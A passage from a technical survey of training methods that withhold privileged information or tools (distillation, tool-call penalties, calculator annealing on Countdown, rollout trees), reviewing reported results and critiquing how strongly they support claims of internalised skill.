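| Hopper | 1,899 | 1,412 | 2,220 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,630 | 1,491 | 1,491 |
| Lunar lander | 233 | 81 | 154 |
| Reacher | −4.61 | −9.35 | −4.69 |

The result for Reacher is suspiciously good. The task is to move the tip of an arm to a target whose position changes each episode, and the missing inputs include all information about that position. A policy without them should not be able to match one that has them, and no other policy tested without the target scored above −9.3. The procedure, as described, collects each batch of experience with the full state visible and blanks inputs only afterward, so the missing information may have leaked into the scores.

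This also makes the other COPOS results less convincing. With another learning algorithm, SAC, annealing had mixed effects and lowered the score on one task from 6,662 to 5,923. *Suphx* is therefore the better evidence that annealing can work.

### Learning from a teacher that knows more

The main alternative to all these methods is *teacher-student distillation*. A teacher policy first learns to solve the task with the privileged information, which is usually much easier. A student policy without that information then learns to choose the same actions as the teacher. The student cannot become dependent on the privileged information because it never receives any. However, it can still learn the wrong behaviour if the teacher acts on facts that the student cannot infer.

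*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of doors. One door gives a reward of 1, but opening it requires a long code that the agent has to learn by trial and error. Three other doors open without a code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and each of the other two gives −2. A teacher that knows which door is good always opens it. A student that imitates the teacher without knowing this learns only to open one of the three doors at random. Its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3, while the best policy without the teacher's information is to learn the code and get a reward of 1.

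Weihs and colleagues call this difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*. They prove that a student that imitates perfectly learns the average of the teacher's actions over situations that look the same to it. This average can be bad even when each of the teacher's actions is good. For example, if a teacher goes left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, for reasons the student can't see, the student learns to choose at random.

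Further training on reward may not repair the damage. In the doors game, the student would first have to unlearn choosing the free doors and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. As a remedy, Weihs and colleagues propose ADVISOR, which adjusts the weight on imitating the teacher in each situation. An auxiliary network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations alone. The student mostly imitates where the prediction is accurate and mostly learns from reward elsewhere. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d is the distance between the teacher's choice and the prediction, and α controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows.

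ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 in the doors game, compared with −0.59 for imitation and 0 for reinforcement learning alone. In a realistic simulator where the agent had to reach a given point, it succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. But when the agent had to find a kind of object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, at 31.6% compared with 29.9% for ADVISOR. In *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022) similarly balanced imitation against reward, and their method outperformed either one alone on six robotics tasks.

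In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out when plain distillation is safe. Let γ measure how well observations distinguish the hidden states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For every γ below 1, they construct a single-decision task where the distilled student earns at least about (1 − γ)/4 less reward than the best possible student, out of a maximum of 1. At γ = 0.5, that is a loss of 0.125. More data doesn't help, because the student is already imitating as well as it can.

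Distillation does work under what Cai and colleagues call the *deterministic filter condition*. The first observation must reveal the starting state, and at each later step the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. The student can then keep track of the state and do what the teacher would do. They prove that the data and computing time needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The condition holds, for example, in a world where the starting state is fixed and actions have no random effects.

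The three rooms probably violate the condition at the first step, since a 5×5 view may not show which room the agent is in. Even classifiers trained on the agents' memories sometimes misidentified the room of an agent without the full picture. But confusing two rooms harms a student only if the teacher would move differently in them, and Kamienny and colleagues do not say how often that happened. The problem is more obvious in Mahjong, because nobody can reliably infer the other players' tiles. *Suphx* reports that simple distillation did not work well there.

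The condition can also fail mildly. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated walking bodies, including a dog and a humanoid, to move using only the last few camera images. Distillation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as more random noise was added to the motors. This agrees with the paper's theory, in which random movement results can leave the student with an error that no amount of imitation removes. Training the teacher with extra motor noise could produce a better student than training it for the exact task, possibly because the noise-trained teacher acts more similarly in states that the student cannot tell apart.

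Later work has often given privileged information to parts of the system that are not needed in deployment. *PIGDreamer* (2025), for example, gives it to the *critic*, a network that estimates future reward during training, and in deployment runs only the parts that work from ordinary observations. No larger replication of privileged information dropout in reinforcement learning appears to have been published since 2020. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) cites the method as a way to prevent over-reliance on signals that will be missing in deployment, but the evidence for that still comes from one small grid world with five random seeds.

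## Models trained with a tool that is always available

Withholding a tool during training is worthwhile only if constant access to it creates dependence. The grid-world experiment did not show whether it does. Experiments with tool-using language models provide more evidence, but their results are mixed. Two models that learned to zoom into pictures did about as well without the tool as models that had never trained with it. But a small model that learned to solve mathematics problems by running code may have lost much of its unaided skill.

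### Zooming into pictures

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* used two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion. Either model could give the corners of a rectangle and receive an enlarged view of that part of the image. Qwen3-VL had learned to use this tool before its release, while Qwen2.5-VL had no explicit training with it. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so tool use itself was neither rewarded nor penalized.

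The researchers tested 21 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved at regular intervals, starting with the untrained version. They used six sets of questions about small details in images. Each checkpoint answered the questions once with the tool and once with no tool in the prompt. The difference is what the tool adds at that point in training:

G = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it

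Any improvement in accuracy with the tool then splits exactly into two parts:

change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without the tool + change in G

The first part is the *intrinsic* change and the second is the *tool-induced* change. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Its last column shows results from a third test, in which the prompt described the tool but the model could not run it.

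| Model | With the tool | Without the tool | Described but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL before training | 42.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL after training | 65.4 | 63.4 | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL before training | 61.2 | 53.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL after training | 74.2 | 69.3 | not reported |

Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy improved by 23.2 points with the tool and 15.0 without it. The other 8.2 points came from the change in G, the tool's effect on accuracy, which rose from −6.2 to 2.0 points. Qwen3-VL improved by 13.0 points with the tool and 16.3 without it, so its G fell from 8.2 to 4.9. *Tool-to-Self* reports a similar decline in G for another vision model, from a peak of 6.4 points to 3.6.

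The researchers added up the size of each change over all of training. The intrinsic part made up about 70% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL. The 95% intervals for the tool-induced share are wide, at 20% to 41% for Qwen2.5-VL and 10% to 31% for Qwen3-VL. The measure also counts increases and decreases alike. Qwen3-VL's 22% tool-induced share mostly reflects the tool becoming less useful, so it is not the tool's share of the improvement.

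The improvement is called "intrinsic" because it appears when the models work without the tool, but training with the tool may still have caused it. Looking at enlarged details could have taught the models to read the original pictures better. The study's no-tool run, mentioned earlier, is the always-off baseline for testing this. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% at the end of that run and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Across the 21 checkpoints, the average absolute difference between the two kinds of training was 1.75 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.91 for Qwen3-VL.

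Such gaps could easily be chance, since the 95% interval around each final score extends about 2.5 points either way. (Elsewhere the study gives the tool-trained Qwen3-VL's final score as 69.3%, the value in the table, which would widen its gap to 1.5 points, still a small difference.) Training with the tool therefore neither noticeably weakened nor improved the models' unaided skill, so randomly withholding it would have prevented almost no loss of skill.

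The researchers also compared the models' answers to individual questions with and without the tool. When Qwen2.5-VL zoomed in on a question that it answered correctly unaided, its chance of getting it wrong fell from 40% to 4% during training. When it zoomed in on a question that it failed unaided, its chance of getting it right rose only from 10% to 13%. For Qwen3-VL, the chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one fell from 16% to 7%, and the chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one fell from 41% to 37%.

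The rescue rates understate the progress somewhat, because the questions a model still fails late in training are harder than those it failed at the start. On three of the test sets, Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions without the tool both before and after training, and still got them wrong with the tool on. It had not used the tool at all on 271 of them. The researchers read 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have zoomed in for 82 of them. So after 1,600 training updates with the tool always available, Qwen2.5-VL was using it too little on the hardest questions.

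### When the tool is described but blocked

So far, "without the tool" has meant visible absence, with no tool in the prompt. The described-but-blocked test measures hidden absence, which shows only when the model tries to call the tool, as in an outage. Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.8 points lower and Qwen3-VL 13.0 points lower when the tool was blocked than when it was removed from the prompt.

The two losses probably have different causes. Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.6% with the tool blocked and 42.2% with it working, so the missing results did not lower its score. The tool's description alone seems to have done so. Qwen3-VL, which had already been trained to use the tool, gained 8.2 points with the tool working and lost 13.0 with it blocked. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, it scored 90.1% with the tool, 82.7% with no tool in the prompt and 57.1% with the tool blocked. It may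 have kept calling the tool for crops that were never returned, or made up what they would have shown.

That is a clear case of dependence, but the training in this study didn't cause it. The blocked scores appear to come from the models before training, because the other scores reported with them match the starting values. These figures don't show whether 1,600 updates with the tool made the models more or less vulnerable to an outage. They might have become less vulnerable, since the training made Qwen2.5-VL less sensitive to the description. The finding that unaided skill survived applies only when the model can see that it has no tool.

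### Rewarding only the answer

A similar reward has a different effect when the task is mathematics and the tool is a Python interpreter. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, first on written examples of tool use and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer only. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students.

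In *TORL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) had seen the same tendency in models that started without any examples of tool use. The share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps. Using the interpreter, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points more than a model trained without it. This comparison doesn't show how the first model would do if it lost the interpreter.

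Zeng and colleagues explain the rise in calls with a simple condition. Calling the tool is the better choice when

P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) > (λ/R) · extra cost of the call

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training puts on cost. A reward for the final answer alone sets λ to zero. The policy should then call the tool whenever this raises its chance of success at all, even by one in ten thousand. Such training corresponds to p = 0, where the reward gives the policy no reason to maintain its unaided skill.

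More calls are not necessarily wasteful. Over the same training, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.4% to 40.0%. The 32-billion-parameter model also learned to call more often on AIME, but on the much easier GSM8K, its calls fell from 1.0 to 0.5 per question.

The evidence of overuse is stronger on questions that a model can already answer. Zeng and colleagues gave GSM8K to 16 models without tools, then took the questions each had answered correctly in at least half of eight attempts. When the models had an interpreter available, they still called it an average of about 0.93 times per question, and most became less accurate. Some of this loss is a selection effect, because the models had answered some of the chosen questions correctly by luck and would also have scored a little lower on a second set of unaided attempts. This effect is too small to explain the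 49-point drop for Llama 3.2, the smallest model.

### Fewer calls, but how much dependence?

Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the number of tool calls. The first was *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Both answers in each pair were correct, but the preferred one used few or no calls and the other used many. In ReTool-32B, a model trained with an interpreter, this cut calls by 82.8%, and accuracy rose by 3 points. In Qwen3-8B, it cut calls by 22.7%, and accuracy rose by 1 point.

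The average of 82.8% is weak evidence about hard problems, because 1,319 of the 1,379 test questions came from GSM8K. ReTool-32B's calls per question fell from 2.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K, but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on AIME 2025. The method should have roughly this effect if the model needs the interpreter more for hard problems.

The second remedy was a *balanced reward*. A correct answer still earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but each call reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05. A correct answer with the maximum of 16 calls earned 0.2, so correct answers always scored higher than wrong ones. Calls fell by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model (from 5.1 to 1.7) and by 60.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model (from 2.8 to 1.1). Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by 0.9 points in the larger one.

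All these results come from tests with the interpreter available. They measure overuse, but a model that makes few calls may still depend heavily on them. Zeng and colleagues ran models without the interpreter, but only to sort questions by difficulty and estimate what the models knew. They did not compare unaided performance before and after changing the reward.

Their figures do allow a rough comparison of ordinary models with tool-trained ones. For each model, they give the number of easy and hard questions and the unaided accuracy on each group. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, averaged 73.61% on the 9 AIME problems that were easy for it and 5.39% on the other 51, so its overall accuracy was

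(9 × 73.61 + 51 × 5.39) / 60 ≈ 15.6%

The same calculation gives the other values in the table. ReTool is the recipe Zeng and colleagues used, which trains on examples and then applies reinforcement learning. All scores are without the interpreter.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 15.6 |
| ReTool-7B | 85.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.4 | 16.0 |
| ReTool-32B | 94.9 | 17.6 |

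The smaller model seems to have lost about three quarters of its unaided accuracy on AIME, while the larger one hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues mention a possible decline in unaided reasoning because few AIME problems were easy for the tool-trained models.

This evidence is weak, though. With the interpreter on, ReTool-7B scores 81.6% on GSM8K by the same calculation but 92.3% in another of the paper's tests, so the scores depend on details of the test. The comparison also lacks a model trained for equally long without the interpreter. Any loss could come from the written examples, the reinforcement learning or both.

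Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, blocked the interpreter for models that had already been trained with it. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with the ReTool recipe and compared them with models trained with an added penalty for interpreter calls. The penalty applied only to correct answers on questions where more than a fifth of the model's attempts succeeded. It cut the 7-billion-parameter model's calls on GSM8K from 0.83 per question to 0.02. In the blocked test, a model that tried to run code received a message that the code had not run and an instruction to keep reasoning. The model trained with the penalty scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 in this test than the one trained without it.

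Fang and Sun take this as proof that the model had internalised the reasoning. But with the interpreter working, the penalised models already led the ordinary ones on AIME 2024, by 2.9 points at the smaller size and 3.3 at the larger. Blocking the interpreter widened that lead by less than 2 points, on a test of only 30 problems. The penalised models may just have been better at mathematics. Without an always-off baseline, we also can't tell how much unaided skill the ordinary model had lost.

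### Why some models keep their unaided skill

The zoom-trained models and the models in *Knowing When to Ask* kept their ability to work without tools. The *Knowing When to Ask* models also lost only a little accuracy when a tool returned useless output. Their training may have helped, because it scored each stage of an attempt separately and penalised the use of tool output that had not improved the chance of success.

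How much a model depends on its tool probably varies with the task. A zoom tool shows the model part of a picture it already has, so the model can often make out the detail without the tool. Long calculations are harder to do without a tool, particularly for a small model that makes arithmetic slips. An effect of model size would be consistent with the difference between ReTool-7B and ReTool-32B, and with Sierra and Xie's small calculator-trained model, which failed almost completely without its calculator.

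The model's initial habits may matter even more. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Qwen2.5-VL almost stopped calling the zoom tool after training without it, even when the tool was available at test time. Qwen3-VL, which already tended to call the tool before this training, behaved much the same whether or not it trained with it. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a vision model rewarded only for accuracy often skipped its tools and guessed from the original image.

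Training on mathematics does not always increase tool calls either. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) gave a code interpreter to models that had already learned to reason at length in words. On problems that needed a lot of reasoning, their average number of calls gradually fell to zero. Zeng and colleagues' models, by contrast, had just been trained on examples of tool use. Li and colleagues' models had not, but their prompt asked for programs, and 40% of their answers contained code from the start.

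A policy practises working alone whenever it answers without calling the tool, even if the tool is available. The agent in *Diversity Over Frequency* used its zoom tool in only about 20% of early attempts and less often later, so most of its attempts were practice without the tool. When 80% of answers contain code, at most 20% of attempts are practice without it, and these are likely to be on the easier problems. This difference would explain why the zoom-trained models kept their skill and ReTool-7B may not have, but no experiment has varied how often a model uses the tool while keeping the model and the task the same.

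A trainer can also guarantee that the model practices without tools, instead of leaving that choice to the policy. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) has the model attempt every training question both with and without tools. Compared with ordinary tool training, this reduced tool calls by 18% and raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points on seven sets of factual and other questions.

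## Mixing rollouts with and without a tool: a small model and its calculator

The most direct test of withholding a calculator during training is a small student project that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on Countdown. The students compared policies trained with the calculator always on, gradually withdrawn and always off, and tested each with and without the calculator. Few larger studies make all these comparisons. But the experiment is too small to settle much, and some of the students' claims are stronger than their results support.

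### The calculator loop and the schedule

The calculator works as in Sierra and Xie's experiment, and each attempt can include up to eight calls. At the end, the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 for anything else.

The calculator's output becomes part of the text, but the model did not choose it, so training has to leave it out. For each attempt, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in the direction

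sum over t of m_t · A · ∇ log π(y_t | all earlier text)

Here y_t is the t-th token, π is the probability the model gave it, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes the token more likely. A is the attempt's advantage. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the calculator. Without the mask, a successful attempt would also train the model to produce the calculator's results itself.

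Because of the mask, the model gets no direct practice at predicting the result of 44 × 19 when the calculator is on. It can still learn which combinations of numbers are worth trying, but most of the practice it needs to internalise arithmetic has to come from attempts with the calculator off.

For the annealed policy, the students drew at random for each attempt whether the calculator was on. At training step t, the probability that it was on was

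p_tool(t) = max(0, 1 − t/T_anneal)

where T_anneal is two thirds of the length of training. The withholding probability p is 1 − p_tool(t), so it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then stays there. In a run of 100 steps, every attempt has the calculator at the start, half have it at about step 33, and none have it from step 67. Each step used 128 puzzles with eight attempts at each. That makes 102,400 attempts in all, about a third of them with the calculator.

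The published settings indicate that the prompt described the calculator only when it was on, so the prompt showed whether the calculator was available. All three policies were trained with RLOO from the same starting point.

The original model, which had already learned Countdown from examples, hardly ever called the calculator, even with two demonstrations in its prompt. With no calls, the three kinds of training would have been identical. The students therefore had it imitate 4,900 correct solutions, each with at least one calculator call, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model 14 times larger. The policies trained from this starting point made five or six calls per attempt when the calculator was available.

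### Scores with the calculator on and off

The students tested each policy on 50 new puzzles, with 16 attempts at each. The last row of the table shows a policy trained without the imitation stage or the calculator.

| Training | Off, pass@1 | Off, pass@8 | On, pass@1 | On, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.484 | 0.615 |
| Always on | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.543 | 0.721 |
| Annealed | 0.368 | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.643 |
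| Always off, no imitation stage | 0.553 | 0.729 | 0.588 | 0.724 |

Of the first three policies, the always-on policy scored highest with the calculator, but without it solved only 3.6% of puzzles, a tenth of the always-off policy's rate. About two thirds of its 800 attempts without the calculator still contained calls to it. The always-off and annealed policies made no such calls. Sierra and Xie's calculator-trained model failed in much the same way, so the evidence for this collapse comes from more than one run.

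In one failed attempt, the model had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It sent 73 − 49 − 41 to the calculator and got nothing back. It then wrote a call containing only the number 17 and repeated it until it ran out of space, having made 135 calls in all without giving an answer. The first call's expression equals −17, though the students say it had found the right value. A working calculator would have exposed the mistake, and the model could then have tried 49 + 41 − 73.

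The students describe the collapse as a failure of behaviour, not ability. They say the model still knew how to solve the puzzles but kept waiting for the calculator. That can be only part of the explanation. About a third of the attempts contained no calls, and if those had succeeded as often as the always-off policy's attempts, the overall score would have been at least 12%. Even if every success came from these attempts, only about 11% of them succeeded. The always-on policy was therefore also worse at working unaided, unless its attempts without calls happened to fall on the hardest puzzles.

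In these tests, the policy called the calculator even though the prompt apparently gave no sign of one. A policy can learn to work both with and without a calculator if the prompt shows whether one is available, but this policy had never seen a prompt without the calculator during reinforcement learning. The annealed policy had seen such prompts, and it worked in plain text whenever the calculator was off.

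### What annealing kept

Annealing and training without the calculator both prevented the collapse. The students had predicted that the annealed policy would beat the always-off policy when both worked unaided. The two policies scored exactly the same at pass@1. The annealed policy led by 0.048 at pass@8, but the 95% intervals extend 0.12 or more either way, and the students call this lead only suggestive.

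They also say that annealing kept most of the benefit of training with the calculator. This seems to rest on the pass@8 scores with the calculator on, where the annealed policy reached 0.643 and the always-on policy 0.721. But the always-off policy reached 0.615 in the same test. The share of the benefit that annealing kept is

(annealed − always off) / (always on − always off)

which is 0.004/0.059, or about 7%, at pass@1 and 0.028/0.106, or about 26%, at pass@8. Switching the calculator on raised pass@1 by 0.116 for the always-off policy and by 0.120 for the annealed one. Both had learned to use a calculator in the imitation stage, and the calls during annealing seem to have added almost nothing.

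These shares are very uncertain because the always-on policy's advantage of 0.059 is smaller than the margin of error on 50 puzzles. But a larger test suggests that the advantage is real. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, also trained models on Countdown with RLOO and tested them on 1,024 new puzzles. After the same amount of training, the model with a calculator scored 56.6% and the one without scored 50.6%.

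Xu and Wang also show that testing on only 50 puzzles can be misleading. They compared a model trained only to imitate calculator use with one that was also trained with GRPO. The GRPO-trained model led at pass@1 by 1 point on 50 puzzles and by 9 points on 1,024 puzzles.

The annealed policy's average reward kept rising after the students withdrew the calculator, from 0.420 at step 67 to 0.485 at step 99. This is their main evidence for internalisation, but a model that trains on puzzles without a calculator should get better at them regardless of its earlier training. To credit the calculator, we would need to see the annealed policy improve faster than the always-off policy or finish ahead of it, and the two finished level at pass@1.

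The annealed policy did reach the same score as the always-off policy with about a third fewer unaided attempts, which counts in favour of annealing. Attempts with the calculator may have taught it roughly as much as attempts without, or the always-off policy may have stopped improving by then. With only one training run per condition, the experiment can't separate these explanations. The reported intervals cover only the choice of puzzles, not variation between training runs.

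The students' example of internalised arithmetic is not very persuasive either. The annealed policy had to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It calculated 44 × 19 as 876 instead of 836 and rejected the result as too large. After trying two more products, it added the three numbers and got 98. The example does show that the policy no longer needed the calculator to finish an attempt, but its arithmetic was still unreliable.

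### The cost of learning to use the calculator

The always-off policy in the first row had seen calculator calls in the imitation stage, so the last row is the better always-off baseline. Its policy beat the annealed policy by 18.5 points when neither could use the calculator. It also scored higher than the always-on policy when the calculator was available, although it had hardly learned to call it. On these numbers, leaving the calculator out of training was the best way to get a good Countdown player.

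The students attribute the loss to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites an earlier skill. The larger model's solutions were longer and in a different style, and 100 steps of reinforcement learning may have been too few for the small model to recover what it lost by imitating them.

They also tried a milder preparation, using 865 solutions that the small model had written itself. The model kept its skill but rarely used the calculator, never averaging more than 0.22 calls per attempt. After reinforcement learning, the always-off, always-on and annealed policies scored 0.551, 0.579 and 0.560 without the calculator, so always-on training caused no collapse that annealing could have prevented. This agrees with the earlier suggestion that constant access does little harm to a policy that rarely uses the tool.

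The two preparations differ in who wrote the solutions, how many there were and how strong a habit they produced, so it is unclear which difference caused the forgetting, or whether a trainer could teach the habit without causing forgetting. Xu and Wang tried a gentler way of teaching the calculator. They took worked solutions from the original training examples, cut off those with a wrong calculation where the error occurred, corrected the value and inserted a calculator call. The model then wrote the rest. This raised pass@1 from 26.4% without a calculator to 35.8% with one. Their main comparisons always leave the calculator on for models trained with it, so they do not show whether those models also came to depend on it.

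A calculator also can't correct every kind of mistake. Xu and Wang found calculation errors in puzzles with three and four numbers, but errors in choosing what to combine were much more common with four. Practicing arithmetic, with or without a calculator, would not remove those errors of choice.

### Rollout trees with text and code branches

Annealing randomly selects which attempts get the tool. *Rollout trees* instead start with plain-text attempts and add the tool partway through. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, used them to train two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, with a Python interpreter as the tool.

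For each mathematics problem, the model first writes two attempts. The method then finds the places where the model was least certain how to continue, ignoring the last fifth of each attempt. At one of these places it inserts a hint, such as a remark that Python might help, followed by the opening of a block of code. The model has to write the code, the interpreter runs it, and the model continues to an answer. The model does this twice from the same place. The method carries out this step three times in total, which produces six branches with code alongside the two original attempts.

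All the branches from one place share the same opening, so training can compare the continuations directly. Let r(s) be the share of correct answers among all the endings that follow from segment s of the tree. The advantage of that segment is

A(s) = [r(s) − r(root)] + [r(s) − r(parent)]

where the root covers all the attempts and the parent is the segment just before s. Suppose that both text attempts fail, while two code branches that split off from the first attempt succeed. Half of the four endings are correct, so r(root) is 1/2. The shared opening leads to three endings, two of them correct, so its value is 2/3. Each code branch has an advantage of (1 − 1/2) + (1 − 2/3) ≈ 0.83. The text that originally followed the opening has (0 − 1/2) + (0 − 2/3) ≈ −1.17. The opening itself gets +0.33, although the first attempt failed.

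The table shows pass@1 accuracy in per cent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions. The middle column is an always-off baseline, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems in plain text.

| Model and test | Before training, text only | Text-only training | Rollout trees, interpreter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 52.2 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 46.4 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
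| 4B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.0 | 65.5 | 66.7 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 68.9 |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 52.1 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 58.9 | 59.4 | 60.0 |

The policy trained with trees did better in every row, by 0.6 to 4.3 points. Li and colleagues say that the method preserves the models' native ability to reason, but all of its scores come from tests with the interpreter on. On AIME 2024, the trained models made more than ten calls per problem, and nobody knows how they would do without them.

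During the smaller model's training, the share of problems on which both text attempts failed but at least one of the six code branches succeeded rose from 36% to about 60%. The initial 36% alone does not show that code helped, because six branches have more chances to succeed than two attempts. If all eight succeeded independently at the same rate, the share could be as high as 47%, depending on that rate. The extra chances therefore cannot fully explain the later 60%. Either the code branches got better or the text attempts got worse, and a test without the interpreter would help show which.

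For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained the same models to imitate successful solutions containing code, which models of the same kind had produced with the help of inserted hints. This lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 64.2% to 35.8%, even with the interpreter available. The students' forgetting problem can therefore also occur in larger models, even when the solutions come from the same model family.

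### Penalising calls on easy problems

A trainer can also leave the tool on and make it expensive to use. The penalty that Fang and Sun added to interpreter calls in correct answers to easier problems works this way. For N calls, with a limit of four, its size is proportional to

sin(π/2 · N/4)

which is 0.38 for one call, 0.71 for two, 0.92 for three and 1 for four. The first call costs the most, so the penalty favours leaving the interpreter alone over merely calling it less often.

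Adding such a penalty to the reward can make training discourage a correct answer as strongly as a wrong one. Suppose a policy makes 16 correct attempts at an easy problem and calls the interpreter in only one of them. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the attempt with the call gets an advantage of −√15, or about −3.9, however small the penalty is. A single wrong answer alongside 15 correct ones would get the same advantage.

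Fang and Sun avoid this by calculating separate advantages for correctness and for tool calls, then capping the second in proportion to the first. With their settings, the penalty can remove at most about 89% of a correct answer's advantage, plus a small constant. When every attempt is correct, the advantage for correctness is zero, so the penalty can be no larger than that constant. One run without the cap became unstable after about 1,100 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.0% on AIME 2025 without the cap and 26.7% with it, but the difference is only two problems out of 30.

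The penalised 7-billion-parameter model almost stopped calling the interpreter on GSM8K, but on the harder AIME 2024 problems its calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45 per problem. The method is meant to do this, but it guarantees practice without the interpreter only on easy problems, where the model needs that practice least. The model outperforms the ordinary one when the interpreter is blocked for both, but this is weak evidence of internalisation, as the previous section explained.

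The penalty had much less effect when the tool was a search engine. Searches fell from 1.00 to 0.95 per question, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. Fang and Sun suggest this was because they stopped training early and because the questions required outside knowledge. The second reason fits the distinction between information-bound help, such as search results, and computation-bound help, such as an interpreter's results.

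### Learning the manual instead of the tool's work

*Tool internalisation* can also mean something different. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to remember the documentation of a large collection of tools, so that the prompt doesn't have to explain what each tool does and what inputs it takes. Each tool has its own token, and the model learns to produce the token from the documentation and the documentation from the token. The model then practises choosing tools for users' requests, before further training by imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning.

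At test time the model no longer has the manual but still has to call the tools, so there are no tool-free scores to compare with those for Countdown. On requests from one of the test sets, it produced exactly the right calls 74.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for a similar system that looked up documentation when needed. Part of that gap comes from the second system's search for the right tool, which was exactly right for only 63.8% of requests.

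A manual is information-bound help, but the model can internalise it because the manual stays the same. The model could not memorise tomorrow's weather this way, even if it remembered how to request a forecast.

### Fixed mixtures

Annealing changes p throughout training, so the Countdown experiment doesn't show which values of p were useful. The obvious next experiment is to train several policies, each with a different fixed p, and test each one with the tool on and off. No published study appears to have done this for a language model's calculator or interpreter.

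In the closest experiment, from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips with six search tools, which returned such things as flights and places to stay. During training, the tools failed at random at rates from 0% to 10%, and performance got worse at 10%. The models were tested only with working tools, so the experiment shows that withholding feedback can hurt performance when the tools work, but it doesn't measure performance without feedback.

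Even a 10% failure rate can do substantial harm because successful plans in the training examples needed about nine calls. If each call fails independently, all nine succeed in only 39% of attempts. A model also can't work out flight information without searching for it, so it can learn little from practicing without the tool except to repeat a failed search.

*Reframe* (2026) uses random withholding for the opposite purpose, to make a model rely more on its tool. The model answers questions about images with the help of a visual tool. After the first successful call, the trainer removes the original image with a fixed probability of 0.5, and the model has to continue from what the tool returned. Withholding reduces reliance on whatever the trainer withholds, which here is the original image.

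*TimeClaw* (2026) uses the term "tool dropout" for a method with a different aim. While its system explores ways of analysing data, the method hides the tools that earlier attempts used most often, so that later attempts use different ones. Other tools remain available, so the system does not necessarily practise working unaided.

The Countdown scores give a rough idea of which values of p to try. If the calculator's absence were hidden, the always-on policy would score 0.543(1 − p) + 0.036p on average, which is below the always-off policy's 0.368 when p exceeds about 0.35. Training runs with p on both sides of this point, some with the absence hidden and others with it visible, would test the threshold argument directly. One run of the students' experiment took about four and a half hours on a single graphics processor, so three runs at each of five values of p would take about 68 hours,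 or twice that to cover both hidden and visible absence.

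## Visual tools withheld call by call

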